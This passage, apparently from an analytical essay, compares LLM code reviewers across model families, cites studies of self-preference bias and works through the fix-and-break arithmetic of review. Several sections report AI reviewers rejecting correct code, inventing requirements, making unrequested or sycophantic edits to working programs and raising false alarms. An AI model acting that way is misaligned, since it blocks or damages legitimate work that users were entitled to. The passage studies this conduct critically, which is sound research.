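The models also differed in a way that F1 doesn't show. GPT-5.4 found about two of the five errors in each piece and Claude about 1.4, but a larger share of GPT-5.4's findings were false. A team that mainly wants to find bugs might prefer GPT-5.4, although Song did not run a separate test on recall.

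Song's doubts about the Claude records apply here too. The GPT-5.4 reviews ran in Codex CLI, which can read files in its working directory. Nobody recorded which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer list, although none of its findings mentions it. Song also excluded 14 sessions in which the other companies' models crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output. Counting those sessions as reviews that found nothing lowers GPT-5.4's result with the request from 32.3% to 30.9%.

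### Code and documents

The ranking changes with the type of work. On the ten pieces of code, the fresh Claude session scored 40.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.4% without it. On technical tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 42.1%, compared with 24.5% for Claude, and all six set-ups with another company's model scored higher than all four with Claude.

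Song suggests that Claude may understand the structure of its own code better than an outside model does. But GPT-5.4, when given the request, found slightly more of the errors in the code than Claude did (40.0% against 36.7%), although its precision was lower (35.6% against 46.9%).

Some of those false findings could have been real bugs that Claude introduced when it first wrote the code. Catching such bugs is the main reason to use a different model, but Song's scoring counts them against it. Nobody checked the false findings by hand, so it isn't clear how much this affected the result.

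GPT-5.4 was also better at finding problems that would arise in a real environment, the type of error closest to hidden state. It found 26% to 31% of these, while every other set-up found 9% to 18%. There were only 30 such errors, and Song didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant, but this is the most encouraging evidence that a second model might notice a bad assumption.

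The results don't support replacing a fresh Claude review of code with a GPT-5.4 review. They aren't strong evidence against it either, because the test used only ten short pieces of code and an answer list that favours the author's model.

### One review of each kind

A team can also use both models. Reviewing without the request in the first run, a fresh Claude session found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 of the 150 (56.7%). Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0, p = 0.006 after correction).

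On the 29 pieces for which every session worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. This gain of 4.1 points isn't significant (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3). Most of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being better at detecting these errors, rather than from combining models. An additional review by Gemini 2.5 Pro found only two more errors, raising the total from 56.7% to 58.0%.

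The 85 is also a favourable figure because the comparison uses the best of Claude's three runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The mixed pairs still look better, but these combinations reuse the same reviews, so they aren't separate confirmations.

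Song also tried the comparison on older published data, in which models had looked for errors in 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. A mixed pair found 0.5 points more errors than two reviews by the same model, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. This doesn't confirm the main result, but it doesn't contradict it either, because the reviewers only had to say whether a response contained an error and the models date from early 2024.

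Reviews by different models must be compared with repeated reviews by one model, because repeated reviews also find new problems, and that gain could be mistaken for a benefit of using different models. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that agents found in 20 repositories with those found by people. Five runs of a single model, Muse Spark 1.3, together reached a recall of 26.7%, higher than any single run.

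Chance differences can also look like a benefit of mixing model families. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, ran review systems that combined models from two families on eight cases, three times each. Two of the set-ups had identical prompts in the first round, yet one detected the planted defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. The second round added only three detections for the first set-up and two for the second. Those gains are weak evidence of a benefit, because the set-ups had already differed by five detections while their prompts were the same.

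*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that combining another model's review findings with those of Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered F1, because the models mostly found the same bugs. But it also reports lower recall for the combined findings than for Haiku alone, which is impossible if the combination keeps everything Haiku found. The result isn't usable until someone explains this discrepancy.

### How far the misses coincide

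Song's figures also make it possible to test whether Claude and GPT-5.4 missed errors independently. If reviewers find A and B of N errors independently, they should have A × B / N in common, so together they should find:

A + B − (A × B / N) = 56 + 64 − (56 × 64 / 150) ≈ 96

Together, the two models found 85 errors. If their misses had been independent, both would have found about 24 of the same errors and both would have missed about 54. Instead, they had 35 in common and both missed 65. When one model missed an error, the other was therefore more likely than average to miss it too.

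This could also happen because some errors are harder to find than others, even if the models share no blind spot from training. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 80% chance of finding each of 75 easy errors, and neither ever finds the other 75. Each will find about 60 errors, with about 48 in common. The formula predicts only 24, even though only the difficulty of the errors links the reviewers. Differences in difficulty between whole pieces can't explain all of Song's result, because the shortfall remained when Song calculated the expected numbers within each piece, but some errors within a piece could still be harder than others.

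The two models also missed some different errors. Claude's first review left 94 of the 150 errors undetected, and GPT-5.4 found 29 of these, or 31%, compared with 43% of all 150. The second Claude review found only eight of the 94, or 9%, although Claude's other two runs found 25% and 19% of all the errors. GPT-5.4 therefore found more errors overall, and its detection rate fell proportionally less on the errors that Claude's first review had missed. This is the best sign in the data that a different model adds more than another attempt by the same model, but it comes from one combination of runs.

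Overlap across all the runs shows a similar pattern. Two fresh Claude reviews overlapped by 52.2%, two GPT-5.4 reviews by 59.3%, and one review of each kind by 46.1%. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash overlapped by 36.5%, partly because Flash found so few errors. If one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 40, they can share at most half of the total, even if the second finds every error the first did.

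Low overlap is also not useful in itself, because two reviewers that invent different problems will overlap very little. In a small security audit of two C libraries, Song found that different models shared 15.2% of their findings on average, while one model given different roles, such as attacker or defender, shared 22.8%. Nobody checked whether the findings were real.

At the other extreme, the first reviewer may leave nothing for a second model to find. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested reviewers from four vendors on five planted defects. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five every time, Claude found all five in two of three runs, and Grok found four every time. The paper presents this as evidence against shared blind spots. That holds for these five defects, but the result provides little evidence about harder ones, which are the reason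 for wanting a second reviewer.

### Weak reviewers and unfamiliar features

Using a reviewer from a different model family doesn't guarantee a better review. Gemini 2.5 Flash's findings were right more often than any other reviewer's, but when it was given the request, it found on average only one of the five errors in each piece. As a second reviewer, it would take up little time with false findings, but it wouldn't add much. Its F1 of 24.0% to 27.0% was no better than the 27.1% Claude scored in the session that had produced the work.

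When both had the request, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 8.3 points, more than any two ways of using Claude did. The uncorrected p-value was 0.020, which would not be significant after correcting for the other comparisons. GPT-5.4 is also from a newer generation, so the two models differ in age as well as price. Still, a reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as its family.

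A different model can also be wrong because of what it doesn't know. If Claude's code uses an option that a library added after the reviewer's training data ends, the reviewer may report that the option doesn't exist. Song searched 1,995 false findings by other companies' models for keywords and attributed 187, or 9.4%, to gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of the 187, the reviewer had claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. Nobody validated the keyword search, so these are rough counts.

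Such false alarms are easy to dismiss if the reviewer can run the code or look up the documentation. They do more harm if the coding agent accepts them and replaces a working feature with an older one.

The severity a reviewer assigns doesn't reliably separate correct findings from false ones either. Other companies' models labelled 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false ones. Claude gave those labels to 54.5% of its correct findings and 28.2% of its false ones.

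### GitHub's Rubber Duck

The rubber duck agent offers evidence from a working product, including the three defects it caught in open-source projects. GitHub tested it on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of large, difficult problems from real repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work and GPT-5.4 criticised it. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 alone:

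share of gap closed = (Sonnet with critic − Sonnet alone) / (Opus alone − Sonnet alone)

GitHub doesn't give the scores for Sonnet, Opus, or Sonnet with the critic, so the 74.7% could describe a small gain or a substantial one. If Sonnet solved 50% of the problems and Opus 54%, closing 74.7% of the gap would raise Sonnet to about 53%. If Opus solved 60%, it would raise Sonnet to about 57.5%. If the gap is small, a few problems solved by chance could also change the percentage a lot.

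Sonnet with the critic scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that involved three or more files and would normally take at least 70 steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems. GitHub doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases, how many problems there were, or how uncertain the figures are.

This is also the vendor's own test of a feature it was launching, and the announcement doesn't report a test with a critic from the same family. A second Sonnet session might also have helped by taking another look, as might Opus, a more capable model from the same family. GPT-5.4 could have improved the result by being better at programming than Sonnet, even if the two share blind spots. The test shows that adding GPT-5.4 helped Sonnet, which is useful to someone choosing that combination, but without those comparisons it doesn't show that the difference in family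 was the cause.

The result covers more than code review, because the critic can also comment on the plan and the tests. GitHub expects the largest benefit at the planning stage. Song's reviewers saw only finished work, so their results could underestimate what a critic can do earlier.

GitHub has since added a Claude critic for sessions in which a GPT model does the work, and switched the critic for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. GitHub says GPT sessions now get the same benefits, but its announcement contains no new measurements. The missing measurements matter because Xiang and colleagues found that the effect of pairing Claude with GPT depended heavily on which one reviewed the other.

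### Do models favour their own code?

Another argument for a different reviewer is that models may favour their own work even when it isn't labelled as theirs. This is hard to test, because a model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that adjust for quality to account for this. Shared errors can also look like favouritism. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

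In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) handled the problem by having several models judge the same pairs of programs. Each judge saw two solutions to a short Python task, without being told who wrote them, and chose the better one. The researchers instructed the judges to put correctness first and ignore comments and formatting.

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had written neither solution, chose Claude's in 63.4% of the same cases, and DeepSeek chose Claude's over its own in 64.2%, so favouritism can account for only the difference of about 11 or 12 points. In the other three pairings, no model clearly preferred its own code. When GPT-5 competed with DeepSeek, all three judges chose GPT-5's solution about 71% of the time.

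Documentation seems to explain most of Claude's preference. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, a short description inside the function, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. When it judged Gemini against DeepSeek, where neither solution was its own, it chose the documented one 76% of the time.

Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, docstrings and type annotations, and gave the local variables neutral names. The programs still passed the same tests. Claude then chose its own solution 47.8% of the time and Gemini chose Claude's 48.9% of the time, so the preference was no longer detectable. A small preference could remain, because 72 pairs had become identical, leaving only 184 to judge.

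The models were also poor at recognising their own code. When a model was shown one solution and asked whether it had written it, accuracy ranged from 49% to 58% after adjusting for a tendency to say yes or no. Guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5 had to choose between its own solution and one by Grok 4 Fast, it identified its own 81.9% of the time, but always choosing the longer solution would have scored 97.5%. After the researchers removed documentation and other surface features, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 45.2%.

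These programs averaged 7 to 20 lines, and most of the judges were small or fast models, so larger models reviewing long changes could behave differently. The judges also chose between two solutions, which is a different task from looking for faults in one. This effect is also different from the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when a model rated an action it had just taken. Moving to a new conversation is enough to reduce that leniency.

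On this evidence, favouritism is a weak reason to pay for a reviewer from another family. If the bias is towards well-documented code, many models share it, and a reviewer from another company could just as easily overrate a faulty function because it has a neat docstring. Removing the documentation before the review would avoid this, but it could also remove a stated assumption that the reviewer should test.

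## When does a reviewer break code that worked?

Song's reviewers only listed problems, so the experiment couldn't show whether a review damages working code. Xiang and colleagues could measure this because their reviewers returned whole programs for hidden tests to check.

### Claude and Codex review each other

Xiang and colleagues drew the 116 problems, all rated medium or hard, from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems. Each problem asks for a single Python file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (called Codex below, after the tool it ran in) each reviewed their own drafts and the other's. These four pairings of writer and reviewer, plus the two sets of unreviewed drafts, made six conditions.

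The prompt asked the reviewer to look for bugs, incorrect logic, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, in a single attempt and without running the code. The pass rates were these:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

No reviewed condition beat Claude working alone. Codex's drafts improved with either reviewer, while Claude's improved with neither and got worse when Codex reviewed them. Counting fixes and regressions separately shows how this happened:

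| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | +21 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | +15 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 0 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | −10 |

To check whether such changes could be chance, Xiang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores every task whose result stayed the same. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, 100 of the 116 results didn't change. Of the 16 that did, 3 were fixes and 13 were regressions. If a review were as likely to fix a program as to break one, this would be like tossing a coin 16 times and getting three heads. The chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is

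p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.021

where the four numbers count the ways to get zero, one, two or three heads. After correction for all the comparisons between the six conditions, p rises to 0.046. If Codex had broken 12 programs instead of 13, the corrected value would have been above 0.05, the usual threshold. The evidence of harm is therefore fragile. The gains on Codex's drafts are on firmer ground, with corrected values of 0.001 for Claude's reviews and 0.022 for Codex's own.

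Xiang and colleagues also compared the two mixed pairs directly. Codex's drafts reviewed by Claude passed 104 times and Claude's drafts reviewed by Codex passed 96 times, but the difference isn't significant (p = 0.14 after correction). The evidence is stronger that Claude reviews Claude's drafts better than Codex does. When both reviewed the same drafts, Claude's review did better on 12 tasks and worse on 2 (p = 0.032).

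At least two of the problems Xiang and colleagues used appeared before the end of both models' training data, although they write that all the problems appeared afterwards, so that neither model could have memorised a solution. AtCoder, a site that runs programming contests, scheduled the contests those two came from for 18 January and 22 February 2025. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 4.7 on data up to January 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* gives a cutoff of 1 December 2025. According to systems-analysis.ru, the latest public release of LiveCodeBench contains no problems from after April 2025, so the whole sample probably predates both cutoffs. Memorised solutions could have raised either model's score without review, and a reviewer could have recalled a published solution instead of finding the fault in the draft.

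### What a fix costs

A review adds a second model call to every task, including those where the draft already works. The cost of each net fix is therefore the extra cost per task, times the number of tasks, divided by fixes minus regressions. Codex alone cost $0.190 per task, and Codex with a review by Claude cost $0.443:

cost per net fix = (0.443 − 0.190) × 116 / 21 ≈ $1.40

The same calculation gives about $0.94 when Codex reviewed its own drafts, so Xiang and colleagues recommend that option when money or time is short. Using Claude as the reviewer instead produced six more working programs for about $15 in total, or roughly $2.50 each. When Claude wrote the drafts, a review by either model cost about $18 or $19 over the 116 tasks and gained nothing.

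But switching the writer from Codex to Claude was far cheaper than adding a reviewer. Claude alone cost $0.226 per task, 3.6 cents more than Codex alone, and solved 23 more problems, so each additional working program cost about 18 cents. Claude alone was also faster than Codex followed by Claude, taking 86 seconds per task instead of 112. These prices are from the time of the experiment, so a team should repeat the calculation with its own models and include the option of having the reviewer write the code.

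### Why the writer's success rate matters

A reviewer can only fix drafts that fail and only break drafts that work. If *p* is the share of drafts that work, *f* the share of failing drafts that the reviewer fixes, and *b* the share of working drafts that it breaks, then

pass rate after review = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

change = (1 − p)f − pb

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) uses this decomposition for models that correct their own answers. It calls 1 − b the confidence level and f the critique score.

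When Codex reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 64% of the failing ones and broke 7% of the working ones, for a net gain of 15 programs. At the same rates, it would have made Claude's stronger drafts slightly worse, because only 10 of them failed and 106 worked. Codex would have fixed about 6.4 programs and broken about 7.7, for a net loss of 1.3.

The change is zero when p = f / (f + b), which is about 90% for Codex's rates and about 93% for Claude's rates on Codex's drafts. Even Claude's review would therefore have added little to the pass rate of a writer that already succeeded 91.4% of the time. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to repeated rounds. If f and b stay constant, the pass rate moves closer to f / (f + b) with each round, whether it started above or below. In practice f would probably fall, because the first review fixes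 the easier bugs.

The net loss was 10 programs, compared with an expected 1.3, so the writer's success rate doesn't explain all of it. Codex fixed 3 of Claude's programs instead of the expected 6.4 and broke 13 instead of 7.7. Chance may explain part of the difference. With only 10 failing drafts, a measured fix rate of 30% has a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%.

Another possible reason is that Codex "corrected" some of Claude's working drafts into the wrong solutions it would have written itself. Codex's own 83 working drafts were all for problems it could solve, but Claude's 106 included at least 23 for problems that Codex had just got wrong. If Codex broke 7% of the other 83, or about 6, the remaining 7 regressions would all be among these 23. This is a guess, but Xiang and colleagues published the result of every task, so someone could check where the 13 regressions fell.

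Xiang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, citing Olausson and colleagues' finding that repairs help most when a stronger model makes them. They acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of the reviewer's strength from that of the writer's success rate. Claude was better at both writing and reviewing, so when it reviewed the weaker model's code, it also had many failing drafts to fix. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give both reviewers the same mix of failing and working drafts.

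Xiang and colleagues also suggest that Claude checks its work more thoroughly before finishing, which leaves less for a reviewer to find. They point out that Claude took 86 seconds to write a draft, while Codex took 38. This could be right, but the models ran on different companies' servers and in different tools, so time is a poor measure of checking.

### Does one model edit and the other rewrite?

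Xiang and colleagues also read through some of the changes. They conclude that Codex, when unsure, tends to throw away the writer's approach and start again, while Claude keeps it and repairs one detail. They present this as an interpretation and didn't count rewrites. Even as an interpretation, it doesn't fit the six cases they describe:

| Reviewer | Writer | What the reviewer did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
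| Codex | Codex | Restored deleted values in a segment tree, a structure for answering questions about ranges | Fixed |
| Codex | Claude | Replaced a wrong method of counting components with a different algorithm | Fixed |
| Codex | Claude | Replaced a sorted list with a heap, another way of keeping values in order | Broken |
| Codex | Codex | Deleted a check that protected an edge case | Broken |
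| Claude | Codex | Removed formatting marks around the program | Fixed |
| Claude | Claude | Changed how the program counted optional digits | Broken |

Their only example of a careful repair by Claude is the segment tree (problem 3688), but according to their own table of cases, Codex made that repair. None of the other cases shows Claude fixing an algorithm. They also cite the deleted check as typical of Codex starting over, but deleting it was a small edit to an otherwise sound program. Only two of Codex's four changes were rewrites, and one of those helped.

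The gain from Claude's reviews may also be overstated, because at least one of its 26 fixes only removed formatting. Codex had left code fences, the marks that set off code in a chat message, around a solution, and the test program couldn't read it. A short script could have removed them. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many of the fixes were like this. If ten were, Codex's real success rate without review would have been 80%, and Claude's reviews would have gained 11 programs instead of 21.

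Other experiments give better evidence that models change more than they need to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted bugs into solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest possible fix for each. Even strong models, including GPT-5.5, often made much larger changes. Telling the models to preserve the original code reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, on a scale based on the amount of text changed. It also raised the share of bugs fixed on the first attempt by 2.3 percentage points.

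Training may encourage this habit. When *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) trained a model to repair code and rewarded only correct results, the repairs became more accurate but the edits got larger. The model learned to rewrite large parts of a program until it found a correct version. Xiang's prompt included no instruction to preserve the draft, and its request for "inefficiencies" may have led to changes such as replacing the sorted list.

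### How often models reject correct code

A reviewer that recognises a correct program has less reason to rewrite it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested whether five models could tell correct code from buggy code, using more than 700 short tasks from three benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. For each task they had a correct program and a buggy one, and asked the models whether the code met the written requirement. The models couldn't run the code.

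Each model judged the programs under three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked the model to explain any "no" and then fix the code. The models often rejected correct programs, which Jin and Chen call overcorrection:

| Model | Benchmark | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
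|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | HumanEval | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

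Asking for an explanation alone more than doubled GPT-4o's false rejections but slightly reduced Mistral's. Asking for a fix as well gave every model in the table a higher false rejection rate than asking only for a verdict. When asked for both on MBPP, GPT-4o accepted almost no buggy programs, down from 19, but rejected 451 correct ones, up from 184. That is about 14 more false rejections for each additional bug caught.

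Half the programs in this test were buggy. When a good writer produces fewer buggy programs, a larger share of the reviewer's rejections are wrong. On HumanEval, under the longest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 36% of the correct programs and over 99% of the buggy ones. If 90 of 100 drafts worked, a reviewer with those rates would reject about 32 working drafts and all 10 broken ones, so about three out of four rejections would be wrong.

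Supposed logic errors, rather than style, were the most common reason for rejecting working code. They accounted for nearly half of the 4,190 false rejections with a stated reason, and the model often gave no example of an input that would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% cited a nonexistent mistake at a boundary, and 12% came from misreading the task. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected the program while explaining that the code was fine.

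Models could also reject a buggy program for the wrong reason. One program counted the digits of a number in a loop that should have stopped at 0 but stopped at 12. The model correctly predicted that the program would give wrong results, but its explanation was missing logic, when the fault was a single wrong value. Across models and benchmarks, 38% to 75% of correct rejections came with an explanation that identified the right type of bug. A reviewer that misdiagnoses a bug this way may rewrite far more code than necessary.

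These are older models and very short programs. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a requirement can have more than one valid reading, so some "false" rejections may be defensible. Most models in the BOBA study were too lenient rather than too strict.

A false rejection breaks working code only if the replacement is worse. Jin and Chen therefore built a filter that runs both the original code and the model's proposed fix on tests. If both pass and behave the same way, or if only the original passes, the filter overrules the rejection. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the model gets up to two more rounds to reconsider.

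On HumanEval, the filter reduced the average rate of false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3%, and on MBPP from 69.0% to 28.9%. For some models, buggy programs got through slightly more often. The starting rates don't always match those in the main experiment (Claude's was 46.0% on HumanEval instead of 36.0%), and Jin and Chen don't explain the difference. The filter also used the benchmarks' own tests, which the correct programs pass by design, so it would probably help less in a project with weaker tests.

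### Deciding whether to change anything

In Xiang's experiment, the reviewer had to return a program in every case. Xiang and colleagues think Codex may have overused the chance to rewrite, and suggest first asking the reviewer whether to intervene at all. How much this would help depends on whether the reviewer can tell which drafts need work. By their figures, if Codex had intervened only where it went on to fix Claude's draft, it would have gained three programs instead of losing ten. Stopping half of all interventions, good and bad alike, would have reduced the loss from ten to about five, but would also have halved the gain when Claude reviewed Codex.

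Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested this on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They applied the correct fix to the code, then gave agents the original bug report. The agents should have left the code alone, apart from tests and documentation. Across five models, they changed it anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they could run the code and see in the project's history that the last change had resolved the issue.

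The wording of the instruction had a large effect on how often agents left correct code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it or make no change | 80.5% | 88.5% |

(The 95% intervals are about 4 to 7 points either way.)

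Telling the agents to reproduce the bug helped only when the instruction also said that making no change was acceptable. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference.

However, the same instruction made agents too passive when the code was still wrong. Gloaguen and colleagues repeated the test on 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already applied a faulty fix. GPT-5.4 mini edited 23% of these programs when given only the bug report, but 6% when given the option to make no change. Its rate of editing correct code had fallen from 40% to 12%, so both rates dropped by about 70%. The agent had become more cautious without getting better at telling good code from bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better, with edits to correct code falling by 44% and edits to faulty code by 36%.

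Letting the reviewer leave code alone did no measurable harm on ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to fix. But a draft sent for review usually looks finished, so it is more like the faulty fixes. The option is therefore probably a good idea when the writer is strong and most drafts work, but a worse one when the writer is weak.

Requiring evidence for each change should separate good changes from bad ones better than general caution does. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) describes a project that used models to write Python libraries with no outside dependencies and compared their behaviour with that of existing libraries. At first, the reviewing models saw the changed code without a fixed specification. They made 19 to 34 findings per module and suggested behaviour that nobody had asked for. Applying their suggestions sometimes improved the project's own benchmarks, but compatibility with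 the existing libraries fell by 5.5 percentage points. The project then required reviewers to tie each finding to a clause of the specification or to code quality, and barred them from suggesting changes in behaviour. Findings fell to four or five per module, and compatibility stopped falling. These were calibration runs during development, so the exact figures matter less than the cause, which was unrequested behaviour similar to the invented requirements in Jin and Chen's study.

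The code's author can apply a similar rule when a reviewer comments on the code without editing it. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents that received mistaken complaints about working code made unnecessary edits in 56% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. When the agents recorded what they had already tested before reading the complaint, they did so in 23% to 50% of cases. With that record, they could ask for a concrete failing case instead of rewriting the code, and they could still accept valid bug reports about parts they hadn't finished.

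## Does telling the reviewer to attack the code help?

"Adversarial review" can mean either telling the reviewer to find fault with the code or having a second agent find fault with the review. A team can do one without the other, and the evidence on each comes from different experiments.

BMad Method's *Adversarial Review*, part of the documentation for a set of AI development workflows, tells the reviewer to assume that problems exist and says it "must find issues". A reviewer that finds none has to analyse the code again or explain why. The rule should prevent a reviewer from glancing at the code and approving it. The documentation warns that the model will also report problems that don't exist, so a person has to decide which findings are real. It gives an example but no measurements. It also recommends a fresh session, so a team that follows the advice and gets better reviews won't know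 whether the instruction or the new context improved them.

### "Verify" or "identify violations"

The closest controlled test of such an instruction is a security study, *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which changed only the text that introduced the code. Eight models judged 870 snippets of C and C++, half of them vulnerable and half harmless counterparts. Under the neutral prompt, the models had to decide whether the code was safe or vulnerable. Under another, they had to verify that it followed secure coding guidelines, and under a third, they had to identify potential violations of those guidelines.

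The table shows five of the models. In each cell, the first figure is recall on the vulnerable snippets, and the second is the share of harmless snippets the model flagged.

| Model | Neutral | "Verify" | "Identify violations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% / 63% | 76% / 68% | 92% / 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% / 86% | 83% / 79% | 94% / 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% / 80% | 91% / 87% | 97% / 94% |
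| Llama 3.3 | 52% / 49% | 38% / 38% | 68% / 64% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39% / 38% | 45% / 44% | 76% / 75% |

Across all eight models, asking for violations raised recall by an average of 16 points over the neutral prompt, but it also raised the false alarm rate by about 20 points. Suppose 10 of 100 changes contain a vulnerability. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates, asking for violations would catch about two more of the ten, but false alarms would rise from about 57 to about 83.

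Across all the contexts Shahriar and colleagues tried, each extra point of recall came with 0.99 extra points of false alarms (95% interval 0.92 to 1.07). The models became more likely to call code vulnerable, but no better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code.

Such false alarms can be harmful. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the open-source project curl permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

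The test was very hard, however, so its results are limited evidence about ordinary review. Even with neutral wording, Claude flagged 63% of the harmless snippets, so it could barely tell them from the vulnerable ones. A reviewer in that position can raise its recall only by flagging more of everything. An instruction to look harder might help more with bugs that the reviewer can recognise when it looks carefully. The models also saw isolated snippets, couldn't run them, and had at most ten words to explain a verdict. "Identify potential violations" is a milder instruction than "you must find issues".

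In a subset of the models, asking for violations raised recall by 11 points on vulnerabilities that require following a program's state or similar reasoning, but by only 4 points on those with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. Shahriar and colleagues point out that the models already caught about 91% of the second kind, which left little room for improvement. They don't give separate false alarm rates for the two kinds, so the larger gain may have come with more false alarms.

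Recall also overstates the gain, because a model can call vulnerable code vulnerable for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 called nine vulnerable snippets safe under other wordings of the prompt, but vulnerable when the prompt attributed them to a senior security engineer. It identified the actual vulnerability in only two of the nine. It was clearly wrong in five, for instance warning of a nonexistent dangling pointer (a reference to memory no longer in use).

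Warning the reviewer that a missed vulnerability could cause a serious breach left average recall about where it was with the neutral prompt, but reminding it that recognising safe code prevents delays lowered recall by 25 points. Adding "avoid unnecessary comments, we need to ship" to a review prompt may therefore lower recall by more than a stern warning about security would raise it.

### Calling the code safe or suspect

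Reviewers often see earlier verdicts on the code, such as a scanner's report or a note that the automated checks passed. Another part of the experiment added a claim to the prompt that an automated analysis had already marked the snippet "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 61% of the vulnerable snippets when the label was "SAFE" and 89% when it was "VULNERABLE". For the harmless snippets, the rates were 51% and 84%.

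GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, flagging 90% of the vulnerable snippets when they were labeled "SAFE" and 81% when they were labeled "VULNERABLE". It may have overcorrected for the explicit label. A milder claim, that the code had passed or failed checks before merging, hardly affected GPT-5.2 but still changed Claude's recall by 10 points.

Attributing the code to a newly hired junior developer instead of a senior security engineer raised recall in the five open models by an average of 18 points, and false alarms rose by a similar amount. Claude's recall barely changed overall because its individual changes nearly cancelled out. When the code was attributed to the junior developer, 12 of Claude's verdicts on vulnerable snippets changed to "vulnerable" and 15 changed to "safe".

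Here, the model raised more alarms about harmless code when told that another tool had flagged it. A flag may be a good reason to look more closely, but closer inspection shouldn't produce more false alarms. Leaving an earlier verdict out of the reviewer's prompt would avoid this influence.

### A sceptical role

*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) varied only the role that the prompt gave the reviewer. One model checked backtests, which run a trading strategy on past data to estimate how well it would have done. It reviewed 48 flawed and 48 clean pieces of code in each of four roles, two of which, "risk manager" and "skeptical reviewer", were somewhat adversarial.

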